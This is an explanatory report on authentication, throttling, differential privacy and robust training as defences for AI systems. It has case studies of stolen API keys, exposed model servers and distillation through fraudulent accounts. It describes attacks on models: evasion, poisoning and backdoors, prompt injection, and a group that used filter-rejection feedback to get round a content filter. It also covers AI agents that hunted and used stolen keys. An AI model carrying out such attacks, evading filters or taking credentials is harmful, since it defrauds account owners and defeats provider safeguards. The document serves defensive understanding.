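# Authentication, throttling, differential privacy and robust training as countermeasures that make AI systems resilient

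## What resilience means for an AI system and what the four countermeasures do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States agency for measurement and technical standards, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build, buy or run AI systems. An accompanying Playbook lists suggested actions. Those on security and resilience are in item 2.7 of *Measure*, the part about testing systems and measuring risk. One of them is to use countermeasures to "increase the range of security conditions" under which a system can return to normal function. NIST gives four examples: authentication, throttling, differential privacy and robust machine-learning approaches.

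Authentication means checking who or what is making a request before the system serves it. The check may involve only a password or key, or it may also establish whether an account belongs to a real and distinct person or organisation. Throttling, also called rate limiting, caps the number of requests or the amount of computation that one user or all users may use in a given time. Authentication and throttling come from ordinary computer security, and websites used them long before today's AI chatbots. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the probability of any outcome of training. Robust training covers training methods that keep a model's behaviour correct when someone has manipulated its inputs or training data. NIST's phrase is slightly broader and would also include methods that act after training, such as running the model on several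 noisy copies of an input and taking the most common answer.

The framework dates from 2023 and NIST is now revising it. One reason, given at the top of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), is that the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes affects the security advice. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence". NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now has that name too and still lists the AI framework, so the new title looks more like a relabelling than a change of subject. The draft's accompanying diagram keeps the framework's four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). NIST has said it will revise the Playbook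 only after the framework, so the wording of item 2.7 remains the current advice.

### Resilience, security and robustness

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, gives two slightly different definitions of resilience. In the first, a resilient system can withstand unexpected adverse events, or keep its functions and structure through change, and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. In the second, a paragraph later, resilience is the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. A system that keeps working normally throughout such an event meets the first definition but has nothing to recover from under the second. Combined, the definitions describe resilience as the ability to withstand an attack or other adverse event, degrade safely, and return to normal function.

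In NIST's usage, security includes resilience as well as the measures an organisation takes to avoid, protect against and respond to attacks. Robustness, in a definition NIST took from an international standard, means that a system maintains its level of performance when its circumstances change.

A system can be resilient, robust or secure without being all three. Suppose a flood of requests knocks out a shop's chatbot for ten minutes, until the operator blocks the senders and service resumes. The chatbot was resilient but not robust, since its performance collapsed. A road-sign classifier that reads a defaced stop sign correctly is robust and has no need to recover. If a thief copies a company's model overnight, the company's security has failed, even though the service may still run perfectly the next morning.

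NIST calls a system secure when its protections maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three traditional goals of computer security. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. A hospital's diagnostic model breaches it if a stranger can work out from the model's answers that a particular patient's file was in the training data. Integrity means that the system does what its makers intended. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers made a sign classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Availability means timely and reliable access, and it fails when users of a chatbot see only an error message. Researchers on machine-learning attacks mostly say "privacy" where other security specialists say "confidentiality", and they use the word for leaks about the model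 as well as about people. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a category called misuse, in which an attacker gets round a developer's restrictions on what a model will do.

### The main attacks

Evasion attacks a finished model through its inputs. The attacker starts with an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and looks for a small change that will alter the model's answer. An attacker with access to the model's internals can find one by a routine calculation, which determines the direction of change that raises the model's error for each pixel, moves all the pixels slightly that way, trims the result to the permitted size of change, and repeats. The photograph still looks the same to a person. Researchers showed in 2004 that such inputs existed for spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks. The method also works on other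 media. The computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner altered sound recordings almost inaudibly so that a speech-recognition model transcribed them as any text they chose.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters training data so that the finished model misbehaves, either generally or on a few chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples teach the model to connect a particular pattern with a particular answer, and the attacker presents the pattern once the model is in use. The first poisoning attacks, in 2006 and 2008, were on systems that detected computer worms and spam. Developers of large models now train them on text from the internet, so anyone who can publish a page can gain some control over training data.

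Two attacks extract information from a model. In membership inference, the attacker works out from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. This is possible because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. In model copying, the attacker steals a model's abilities by sending it a great many questions and training another model on the replies. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers routinely use it legitimately on their own models.

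Overload is an attack on availability. The simplest way to overload a system is to send more requests than its servers can handle. An attacker can also do the same damage with fewer requests by crafting inputs that take the model unusually long to process. NIST lists this as an energy-latency attack.

Prompt injection targets assistants built on language models. Such an assistant may read web pages or e-mail for its user, and it receives the user's request and the page as one run of text. An attacker can hide an instruction in the page in the hope that the model will follow it. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and classifies it under availability, integrity and privacy, because the harm depends on the hidden instruction and on what the assistant can do. Assistants can now do more than they once could. In November 2026, Hamin et al. (2026) issued *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a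 draft of the taxonomy's next edition, open for comment until December 18. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with software tools, and has a separate index for them.

### Attackers who send queries and attackers who hold the model

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the system and knowledge of it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of an online service can, but knows little or nothing else about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. An attacker who has the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, can compute an evasion attack directly and try any number of inputs on their own computer, unobserved. Many attacks fall between the two, such as when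 the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters.

NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that everybody uses. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system holds up in the worst case. The gap between the two is smaller than it looks, because an attacker with only query access can estimate how to change an input by testing many others, or can build the altered input on his own model and send it to the target, where it often works too.

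Authentication and throttling run on the provider's servers, so they don't apply when an attacker runs the model on his own machines, after stealing it or downloading a published copy. They may also miss an attacker who poisons the training data, since he may never send the model a request. Differential privacy and robust training shape the model's parameters, so every copy keeps their protection, at least until someone retrains it.

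### What each countermeasure limits

NIST does not define the "range of security conditions" in its recommendation. The conditions are most usefully read as what an attacker has and can do. In the same item, NIST advises organisations to document the range of conditions under which their red teams, the staff or contractors who play the attacker, have tested a system. Each countermeasure extends the range of conditions in a different way.

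| Countermeasure | What it limits | How a tester might state the range |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Who may ask | The credentials, or the number of separate identities, that an attacker must obtain before the system answers |
| Throttling | How much they may ask | Requests per minute or computation per day, for one user or for all users |
| Differential privacy | How far one training record can move the model | The privacy budget, written ε; a smaller number is a stricter limit |
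| Robust training | How far an altered input can move the answer | The largest change to an input at which the model still answers correctly |

These quantities are largely independent, and limiting all of them can still leave a system open to attack. In a prompt injection attack, for example, a user with a valid account might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains malicious instructions. This single request is far below any rate limit and has nothing to do with the training data. The page is also not a slightly altered version of a harmless one, so a guarantee about small changes to an input doesn't apply. Of the four countermeasures, only some broader form of robust training might help.

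Throttling usually counts requests by account, so its effectiveness depends on authentication. With a limit of 100 requests an hour per account, an attacker who opens 1,000 accounts may send 100,000. Throttling also need not be a fixed cap. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit organisation for software security, treats it as one possible response to a detected attack, alongside filtering, escalation to staff and containment. The choice depends on the certainty of the detection and the potential harm. Used this way, throttling slows only the suspicious session.

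### Whether differential privacy makes a system resilient

Of the four countermeasures, differential privacy fits the recommendation least well. It protects training data, but it does not help a server cope with heavy load or help an operator restore one. NIST also recommends it in the Playbook's item on privacy, for organisations that share information about a dataset with the public, and it seems to belong there. The idea of recovery also applies poorly to leaks, because restarting a system cannot undo what a stranger has learned, such as the fact that a patient's file was in the training data.

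Differential privacy arguably helps a system withstand attacks because it limits the damage in advance. If the privacy limit is strict, an attacker who tries membership inference can do little better than guess. The operator then has no breach to repair and no reason to take the model out of service, whereas a model that has leaked medical records might have to go offline for retraining.

The other argument is that differential privacy also limits poisoning, and so would protect integrity as well as confidentiality. If no single record can move the model far, little can be learned from the model about any one record, and a single poisoned record can do little harm. But this protection weakens with every record the attacker adds, and someone able to plant one poisoned document can often plant hundreds. Experiments are needed to determine how much protection remains at privacy budgets that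 are practical for developers.

Robust training is meant to keep the model from failing, so it does not restore anything either. Authentication and throttling contribute more to recovery in the literal sense of a return to normal function, because an operator can revoke the key of an abusive account and a server that rejects excess requests can clear its backlog. Much of recovery also depends on things that none of the four provides, namely earlier versions of the model that the operator can bring back and staff who know what to do. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers a May 2026 meeting where more than 400 participants discussed topics including gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to AI incidents. The agency's planned work includes updating its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and possibly creating new resources to help model developers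 prepare.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Defences often look good until somebody tries one, and NIST describes "a history of publishing defenses" that researchers had tested against fairly weak attackers and that stronger attacks later broke. Defensive distillation is a well-known example. It trains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier network, which left the usual evasion methods almost no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner then broke it with an attack that optimised a different quantity. Distillation had blocked the standard way of finding misleading inputs, but the network was still about as easy to mislead as before.

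The same thing can happen to the other countermeasures. A rate limit stops a script that sends requests at full speed, until its author learns the limit and slows the script to just below it. An identity check stops people who have no documents, but it also creates demand for forged ones. Tests that use old attacks measure how well a defence works against attackers who have not noticed it.

Differential privacy is a partial exception. Its limit follows from a proof about the training procedure, so it holds whatever the attacker knows, provided that the software carries out the procedure correctly and the limit covers what needs protection. A limit on one record gives much weaker protection to a person who appears in fifty. Most of machine learning has no comparable guarantee. NIST points out that the widely used algorithms lack the security proofs on which modern cryptography often relies,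 and that mathematicians have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. In June NIST (2026) announced a further proof, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model in which operators keep monitoring and updating their systems. The older Playbook likewise advises changing the countermeasures in response to tests and to events in production. NIST also suggests measuring "time-to-bypass", which is how long a tester needs to get round a defence.

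### What the countermeasures cost

Defences have drawbacks for users and operators even when nobody is attacking. One is lower clean accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on inputs that nobody has manipulated. Robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs manipulated by a stated attack within a stated limit. Raising robust accuracy tends to lower clean accuracy, and NIST describes this trade-off as inherent. Privacy techniques can also lower clean accuracy, particularly where data are sparse. NIST adds that this affects decisions about fairness, presumably because the groups with the fewest records stand to lose the most accuracy.

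Robust training also requires more computation. In adversarial training, its main form, the developer repeatedly generates attacks against the model and trains it on them with the correct answers. Each attack takes extra passes through the network. Methods that formally verify a model's output need even more computation. Authentication and throttling cause delays, which are a smaller burden but more visible. An identity check may hold up a new customer for days, and a throttled request waits in a queue or is rejected with an instruction to try later.

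The drawback that operators most easily overlook is that a countermeasure can refuse legitimate users. A laboratory that sends a burst of 50,000 questions to evaluate a model can look much like a competitor copying it, and a strict limit will stop both. NIST advises that measurements of accuracy should consider false positives and false negatives. A countermeasure can be measured the same way, by counting the genuine users it turns away and the attackers it lets through. The second count means little without the first, because a service that turned everyone away would let no attacker through. Many refused users never complain. They go to another provider, and the operator records only a blocked request.

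## Stolen keys and unprotected model servers

Authentication can fail because an attacker obtains the secret it relies on, or because the operator never switched it on. Both have happened to AI systems on a large scale since 2024. In most of the known cases, the attackers wanted to run a model at someone else's expense.

### How a service checks a request

Programs send requests to a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which specifies the address and format of each request. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen access, describes two ways to authenticate a request to Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft's cloud customers use OpenAI's models.

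Most Azure services authenticate requests by default with an API key, a string of 52 random letters and digits. The customer copies the key from a web page into a program, which sends it with every request. The server looks up which account the key belongs to, runs the model and bills that account. A valid key is practically impossible to guess, but the server cannot tell who sent the request, so anyone with a copy of the key can use the model on the customer's account until somebody replaces the key.

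The alternative is a token, which a person or program receives after signing in to an identity service and attaches to later requests. Such tokens often expire after about an hour, and the holder must then sign in again or renew the token. A thief can also use a copied token, but only until it expires.

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, such as a code from the person's phone, so a stolen password is not enough. It does not check each API request, because programs often run with nobody present to enter a code. It can therefore protect the web page where a customer creates API keys, but not a key that has already leaked.

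After authenticating a request, the server checks what the sender is allowed to do. A customer can limit a key to one task. For example, the key in a shop's chatbot might be able to call one model but not create more keys or turn on other services.

### Cloud credentials stolen to run models

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described an attack that researchers at Sysdig, a cloud-security company, had observed. The attackers broke into a server through a 2021 flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites. They copied the cloud credentials stored there and tried to use them to run Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Web Services (AWS).

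The attackers had a script that could check credentials for ten AI services. To test the AWS credentials without running a prompt, they asked a model for an answer with an impossible maximum length of minus one. An error about the length, rather than "access denied", meant that the credentials could run models. The attackers also checked whether the owner kept records of prompts. Sysdig found signs that they were using a reverse proxy, a relay server that attaches the stolen credentials to many users' requests, which lets its operator sell access without revealing the credentials.

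Brucato reports no measured loss and does not say what ended the attack. His worst-case figure of $46,080 a day assumes that an attacker uses the full quota of 500,000 tokens (fragments of words, not login tokens) a minute in each of four regions, around the clock, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens. This would also exhaust the owner's quota, leaving the owner unable to use the models.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, a follow-up published four months later, reported that such attacks had become more common. According to CyberInsider, Sysdig saw a tenfold rise in requests by July 2024. Most of the prompts were for role-play, and many attacks came from Russia and other countries under sanctions, where large technology companies restrict access to their models.

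By 2026 bills had reached the size of the early estimates. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, its incident-response business. According to the summary in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026), fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations had run up $1 million before anyone cut off the access. One reseller, Jet Night, offers "unlimited" use of leading models for about $60 a month. In one incident an attacker supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. Jet Night has admitted to outages, which Google thinks happen when victims notice the theft and revoke their keys. Revoking a key therefore seems to end that theft, but the reseller can carry on with other keys.

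### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate images that its rules prohibit. It attributed the activity to a group it calls Storm-2139, and in December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia.

According to the complaint, users could generate images without writing code by typing a description into a program called de3u. The program passed the description to a reverse proxy, which attached a stolen key, forwarded the request to Azure and returned the picture. De3u also showed when Microsoft's content filter had rejected a prompt, which helped the group find ways around the filter. The proxy software was named oai-reverse-proxy, and Sysdig had seen a program of the same name in its own case. The software was open source, so this doesn't show that the same people were involved.

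Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. It says they stole keys from multiple customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It states its loss as "at least $5,000", the threshold for a claim under the US computer-fraud statute, but says its costs were well above that. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a Microsoft blog post, reproduces an e-mail to the company's lawyers that mentions a relay with more than 3,500 users and the possible theft of millions from Azure. These figures are weak evidence, because several such e-mails came from suspected members of the network trying to blame one another.

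It is also unclear how the group got all the keys. The blog post says members scraped exposed credentials from public sources. The complaint says the precise method is unknown for all the keys, and it mentions a defendant with a history of activity on a website that trades in stolen data.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, and Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the court unsealed the case in mid-January 2025 and that Microsoft named developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam on February 27. All of this is a plaintiff's account, and Jet Night's business suggests the trade survived.

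### Model servers that ask for no key

Ollama is free software for running language models on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. People presumably do this to reach their model from elsewhere.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys on *Silent Brothers*, which counted 175,108 servers open in this way across 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) puts China's share at a little over 30%. The total overstates how many servers were available at any one time, because the scanners saw 36% of them only once, while about 23,000 persistent ones produced most of the observations.

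SentinelLABS counted servers that anyone could reach but did not measure how many had been abused, so there is no figure for losses. An intruder would use the owner's electricity and computing time rather than run up a provider's fees. The more serious danger is that a stranger who can send a model a request may also be able to use its tools. About 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. At least 201 servers also ran standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety limits.

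Nothing has ended this exposure. A cloud company can shut down a customer's server, but nobody can do that to a computer in someone's home. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method, so their owners are also hard to warn.

### AI agents that hunt for keys

The best-documented case of 2026 involves decoys, not a known victim. Amazon's threat-intelligence team runs servers that imitate AI services to record attacks. Between October 3 and November 5, AI agents built on ARTEX, an open-source security-testing tool, sent requests to these decoys. According to Heaton, the requests included the agents' own notes on their campaigns, so Amazon could read what they were looking for.

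The agents mostly targeted software that holds keys for several AI providers at once. They tried the default master key on LiteLLM, which routes requests to different companies' models. An operator who had never changed that key had in effect no authentication. In the largest campaign, the agents ran on AI billed to stolen keys and looked for more keys. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that little is known about the effect on victims. The FBI said in an alert issued the same day as Amazon's report that some attackers using ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The dates cover only what Amazon observed, and the campaigns may have continued.

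Agents also leak their own keys. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, reports 572 pieces of text that looked like API keys in posts by 101 agents, though these were not necessarily working keys. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends keeping the key out of the agent's reach. The agent writes the request without the key, and a separate program that stores the key then adds it.

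That program then has to be trustworthy. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes a flaw in a tool that isolates coding agents and supplies keys on their behalf. The tool recorded which internet addresses a developer approved but did not check the destination again on later runs, so a malicious update to an add-on could send the key to an attacker. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI and Anthropic, until Docker fixed it on November 30.

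### What each check would have stopped

No single check would have stopped all four attacks. The table gives a judgement on each, based on how the attackers got in.

| Check | Cloud theft of 2024 | Storm-2139 | Open Ollama servers | Agents hunting for keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | No, the attackers had valid credentials | No, the attackers had valid keys | Yes | Yes, unless the operator kept the default |
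| Short-lived token | Partly | Probably | Yes | Partly |
| Multi-factor login | No | No | Yes, but impractical for programs | Only at administrators' login pages |
| Permission for one task | Probably | No | Would limit the damage | Would limit the damage |

Short-lived tokens work best against attackers who find old secrets, as Storm-2139's members apparently did. They work less well against someone who has taken over a server and can collect a fresh token whenever the server does. They also may not stop a thief who acts quickly. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, planted fake AWS credentials on decoy machines and found that one operator tried them on Amazon's model service within ten seconds of each theft. Even so, a token that expires after an hour limits the loss, which would be $1,920 at Brucato's worst-case rate.

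Limiting permissions would probably have stopped the attack that Sysdig saw, provided the website did not need to run AI models. It would have done little against Storm-2139, because the thieves only wanted to make images, and a company that has paid for an image-making service needs a key that allows this.

Attackers can also get around multi-factor login by tricking employees into handing over a live login token. Heaton describes a group in Google's report that set up a fake page inviting employees to join an AI users' group. The page sent them to the real provider's site and then asked them to copy back a block of technical text. That text contained the token, which gave the group access to the account without the password or the code from the employee's phone.

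### How good the evidence is

Most of this evidence consists of incident reports and scans, and much of it comes from companies that sell security products. These sources describe victims but do not compare them with similar organisations that had better protection. Brucato, Microsoft and SentinelLABS do not report how often accounts were compromised with and without multi-factor login or short-lived tokens, so their reports cannot show how much either measure helps.

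*Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Markovic, 2026) reports an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University. Over four months, they published 300 decoy software packages, each containing working keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first round of 100 packages, bots used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes.

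In the second round, the researchers restricted the permissions of some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys. Thieves emptied the accounts behind unrestricted keys but never tried to run a model with a restricted one. Part of this result may follow from the experiment's setup, since the restricted keys could not run models. But the thieves evidently checked permissions before spending anything, which supports Heaton's view that a restricted key has little resale value.

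The experiment also offers indirect evidence about short-lived tokens. The OpenAI keys were briefly tested and then lay unused for weeks, until someone sent 143 requests with one of them in under 24 hours and emptied the account. The researchers suspect that thieves had resold the keys and that buyers used them later. A token valid for an hour would have expired by then, but it would not have stopped the bots that used an AWS key within seconds.

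Evidence that leaked keys keep working is stronger, though it again comes from a vendor. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, released alongside a new product, retested 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public since August 2022. In August 2026, 88% still worked, and the median age of these was five years. All the keys had worked when the company first found them, so the figure shows how seldom owners replace a key after a leak, not how many keys leak. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) gives a minimum for the number of leaked keys, reporting 1,748 valid keys to 14 services exposed on web pages.

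However, the agents that Amazon watched placed little value on keys that had been public for more than 30 days, possibly because they assumed other thieves had already used them. A key can also still let someone log in without letting them run a model.

### What it costs to protect keys

Replacing a key is simple only if the owner knows where it is. Revoking a key stops every program that still uses it from working, and deleting it from the source code leaves copies in the code's history. KIberblick's *Ein Token von 2023, gefunden in 25 Minuten* (2026) gives an example from Baseten, an AI model hosting company valued at $13 billion. A security firm's testing agent, given no credentials, took about 25 minutes to find an administrator's token in a software package built in March 2023. The token still worked in July 2026.

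If each program has its own key, revoking a key interrupts only that program, but the owner has more keys to keep track of. Tokens remove much of this work but take longer to set up. A developer must register the program with the identity service and assign it a role before it can send requests, whereas pasting in a key takes seconds. Microsoft advises customers to use its identity service for finished products, but keys remain the default on most of its cloud services.

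Tokens also make every program depend on the identity service. If that service fails, programs lose access when their tokens expire, even though the model is running normally. An employee who loses the phone that receives login codes also cannot sign in until an administrator confirms their identity, and an attacker may pose as the employee and try to persuade the administrator to grant access.

A large company can assign staff to all this and set a spending limit in case they miss something. The owner of a home Ollama server has no such staff and may not know that the server is open. Someone who uses the model only at home needs only Ollama's default setting, which keeps strangers out. Someone who wants to reach it from elsewhere has to set up and maintain a login to keep strangers out, although the server works just as well for the owner without one.

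## Networks of fraudulent accounts that copied Claude and other models

A company can copy a rival's model by opening accounts under false names, paying for access and saving the replies. It doesn't need to steal API keys. Each request carries a valid key, so checking keys does not block it. The weak point is the broader kind of authentication, which checks that each account belongs to a real and distinct person or organisation. When that check fails, throttling fails too, because most limits apply to individual accounts.

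### What Anthropic and the US agencies reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using distillation to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It says the three got around this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

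MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. Both sought Claude's skill at writing code and operating other software. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000, but its requests were unusual. It had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, to use the grades in training its own model. It also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind finished answers and write it out step by step, which produced worked solutions to train on.

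Few of these prompts would look suspicious alone. Anthropic gives a typical one, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The copiers were detectable because they sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude in the meantime, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

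Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named all four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory. According to the advisory (2026), billions of tokens have been taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024.

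### Why a limit on each account did little

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month that would be 22 a day, which a programmer who works with Claude can easily exceed. Moonshot's accounts were busier. It had hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 each. A limit on exchanges per account would have slowed Moonshot sooner than the other campaigns. But a shop's chatbot might also answer 3,400 customers in a month, and a provider that wants the shop's business cannot set the limit below that.

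The table shows how long a network of 24,000 accounts would need to collect 16 million exchanges under different limits.

| Limit | Most the network can send in a day | Time to reach 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a day for each account | 2,400,000 | 7 days |
| 10 a day for each account | 240,000 | 67 days |
| 100 a day for each group of 100 linked accounts | 24,000 | 22 months |
| 100 a day for the one owner of all the accounts | 100 | 438 years |

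Making the limit ten times stricter delays the copier by two months, but it would also cut off many honest users by midday. Treating linked accounts as one customer delays the copier far longer and does not affect honest people with a single account. A limit on all users together, which providers use to protect their servers, would not help, because the copier's requests would count towards the same total as everyone else's and honest customers would be restricted too.

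Slowing down someone who is copying a model has some value even if it doesn't stop them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains. They also depend on how much computing power the copier has for training, which limits on requests can't change.

A campaign against OpenAI's models spread its requests even more thinly. According to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests on July 24 and 25, or about four each, which is too few for any usable limit to block. OpenAI eventually linked more than 15,000 accounts to the campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

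Some copiers use their accounts as heavily as they can. The US agencies say that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The agencies therefore advise providers to compare each account's usage with the usage expected for its subscription, and to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage. A copier who knows about these checks can avoid them by using more accounts and using each one less.

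### How a provider links accounts

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, sorts the evidence a provider can use into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who holds the account, where the requests come from, and how the account behaves over time. The provider groups accounts that share something strangers seldom share, such as a payment card, then checks whether each group acts together. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing, which suggested that somebody was spreading one workload across them.

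One shared detail is weak evidence that accounts are coordinated, because thousands of students may reach a model through one university's network address, and a firm may pay for all its employees' accounts with one card. The evidence is stronger if 300 accounts share a few cards, send prompts built from the same template and all switch to a new model on the day of its release.

Anthropic says it has high confidence about which company was behind each of the three groups of accounts. It says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek through request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. In Moonshot's case, it says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic describes this evidence but has not published it, so outsiders cannot check how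 good the matches were.

A provider also sees only its own traffic. Customers can buy Claude through Amazon Web Services as well as from Anthropic, and requests made through AWS go to Amazon. CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share customers' prompts and replies with the companies that make the models. Other services route requests to whichever provider is cheapest or has spare capacity. If a copier divides the work among several of these channels, each company sees only part of it.

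The US agencies recommend that model developers, cloud companies and routing services compare what they see, and Anthropic and OpenAI both say they share technical indicators with other providers. Part of the obstacle is privacy that customers want, since a hospital or law firm may have chosen a cloud service because the model's developer cannot read its prompts.

### Why the copiers outlasted the bans

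According to Anthropic, the laboratories mostly bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell Claude and other models through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. Banning one account removes about 0.005% of that network's capacity, and the law and policy journal Just Security reports that replacements appeared within hours. The US agencies say some copiers also had software that automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked the first.

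The proxies also have ordinary customers, and they mix these customers' requests with the copiers' to make detection harder. Anthropic's regional ban probably contributes to this. A programmer in Shanghai who wants Claude for honest work cannot buy it from Anthropic, so he goes to a proxy, known in the trade as a transfer station, and his requests help hide the copiers'. The ban still makes access less convenient and gives Anthropic grounds to close an account without proving that its holder copied anything, but it also sustains demand for the proxies.

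Banning a whole group of accounts at once works better than banning them one by one, because the operator loses accounts faster than he can replace them. OpenAI now bans accounts in groups. It takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), and the pace rose sharply over the summer. The weekly figure measures effort better than success, since it would also stay high if a network replaced every banned account.

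Bans on this scale are bound to affect some honest customers. On November 8, users on Reddit and in Chinese developer forums complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, says those affected included subscribers who paid $200 a month. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, says many of the affected accounts had been used to resell credits, share a subscription or pass on other people's requests. Others belonged to people who said they had used ChatGPT only for themselves, in one case to read research papers on the free version. These claims of innocence come from the users themselves, and the link to distillation was speculation at the time.

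Even an accurate test can flag many honest accounts, because copiers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its test catches 90% of the fraudulent ones but wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. It would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones. If the provider banned them all, nearly a third of the banned accounts would be honest. Appeals can reverse these bans, but slowly. 机器之心 mentions a security researcher who waited 11 days for an apology and the return of his account after OpenAI banned him for reverse engineering.

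### Identity checks

Instead of guessing which accounts belong together, a provider can ask for proof of identity. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required a government-issued identity document from organisations that want to use its most advanced models through the API. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so verifying 24,000 organisations within 90 days would take 24,000 documents. Anthropic said in February that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most often.

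Around November 2, OpenAI also began to limit how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card, 机器之心 reports. This makes it harder to hold many accounts, and OpenAI doesn't have to ask for documents. A proxy operator can still buy more cards and devices, so the limit only makes each account more expensive. A document check raises the cost more, but an operator can still pay people to verify accounts and hand them over, or buy accounts that have already passed.

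Identity checks reduce customers' privacy. A provider that holds identity documents can connect a person's legal name to everything they have asked, including questions about illness, debt and marriage. If the records leak, customers cannot change details such as their date of birth. The checks also exclude people who have no document that the provider accepts, and may deter dissidents and journalists' sources from using the service. These drawbacks are easier to justify for customers with bulk API access than for people who ask a few questions a day, but the copiers used both types of account.

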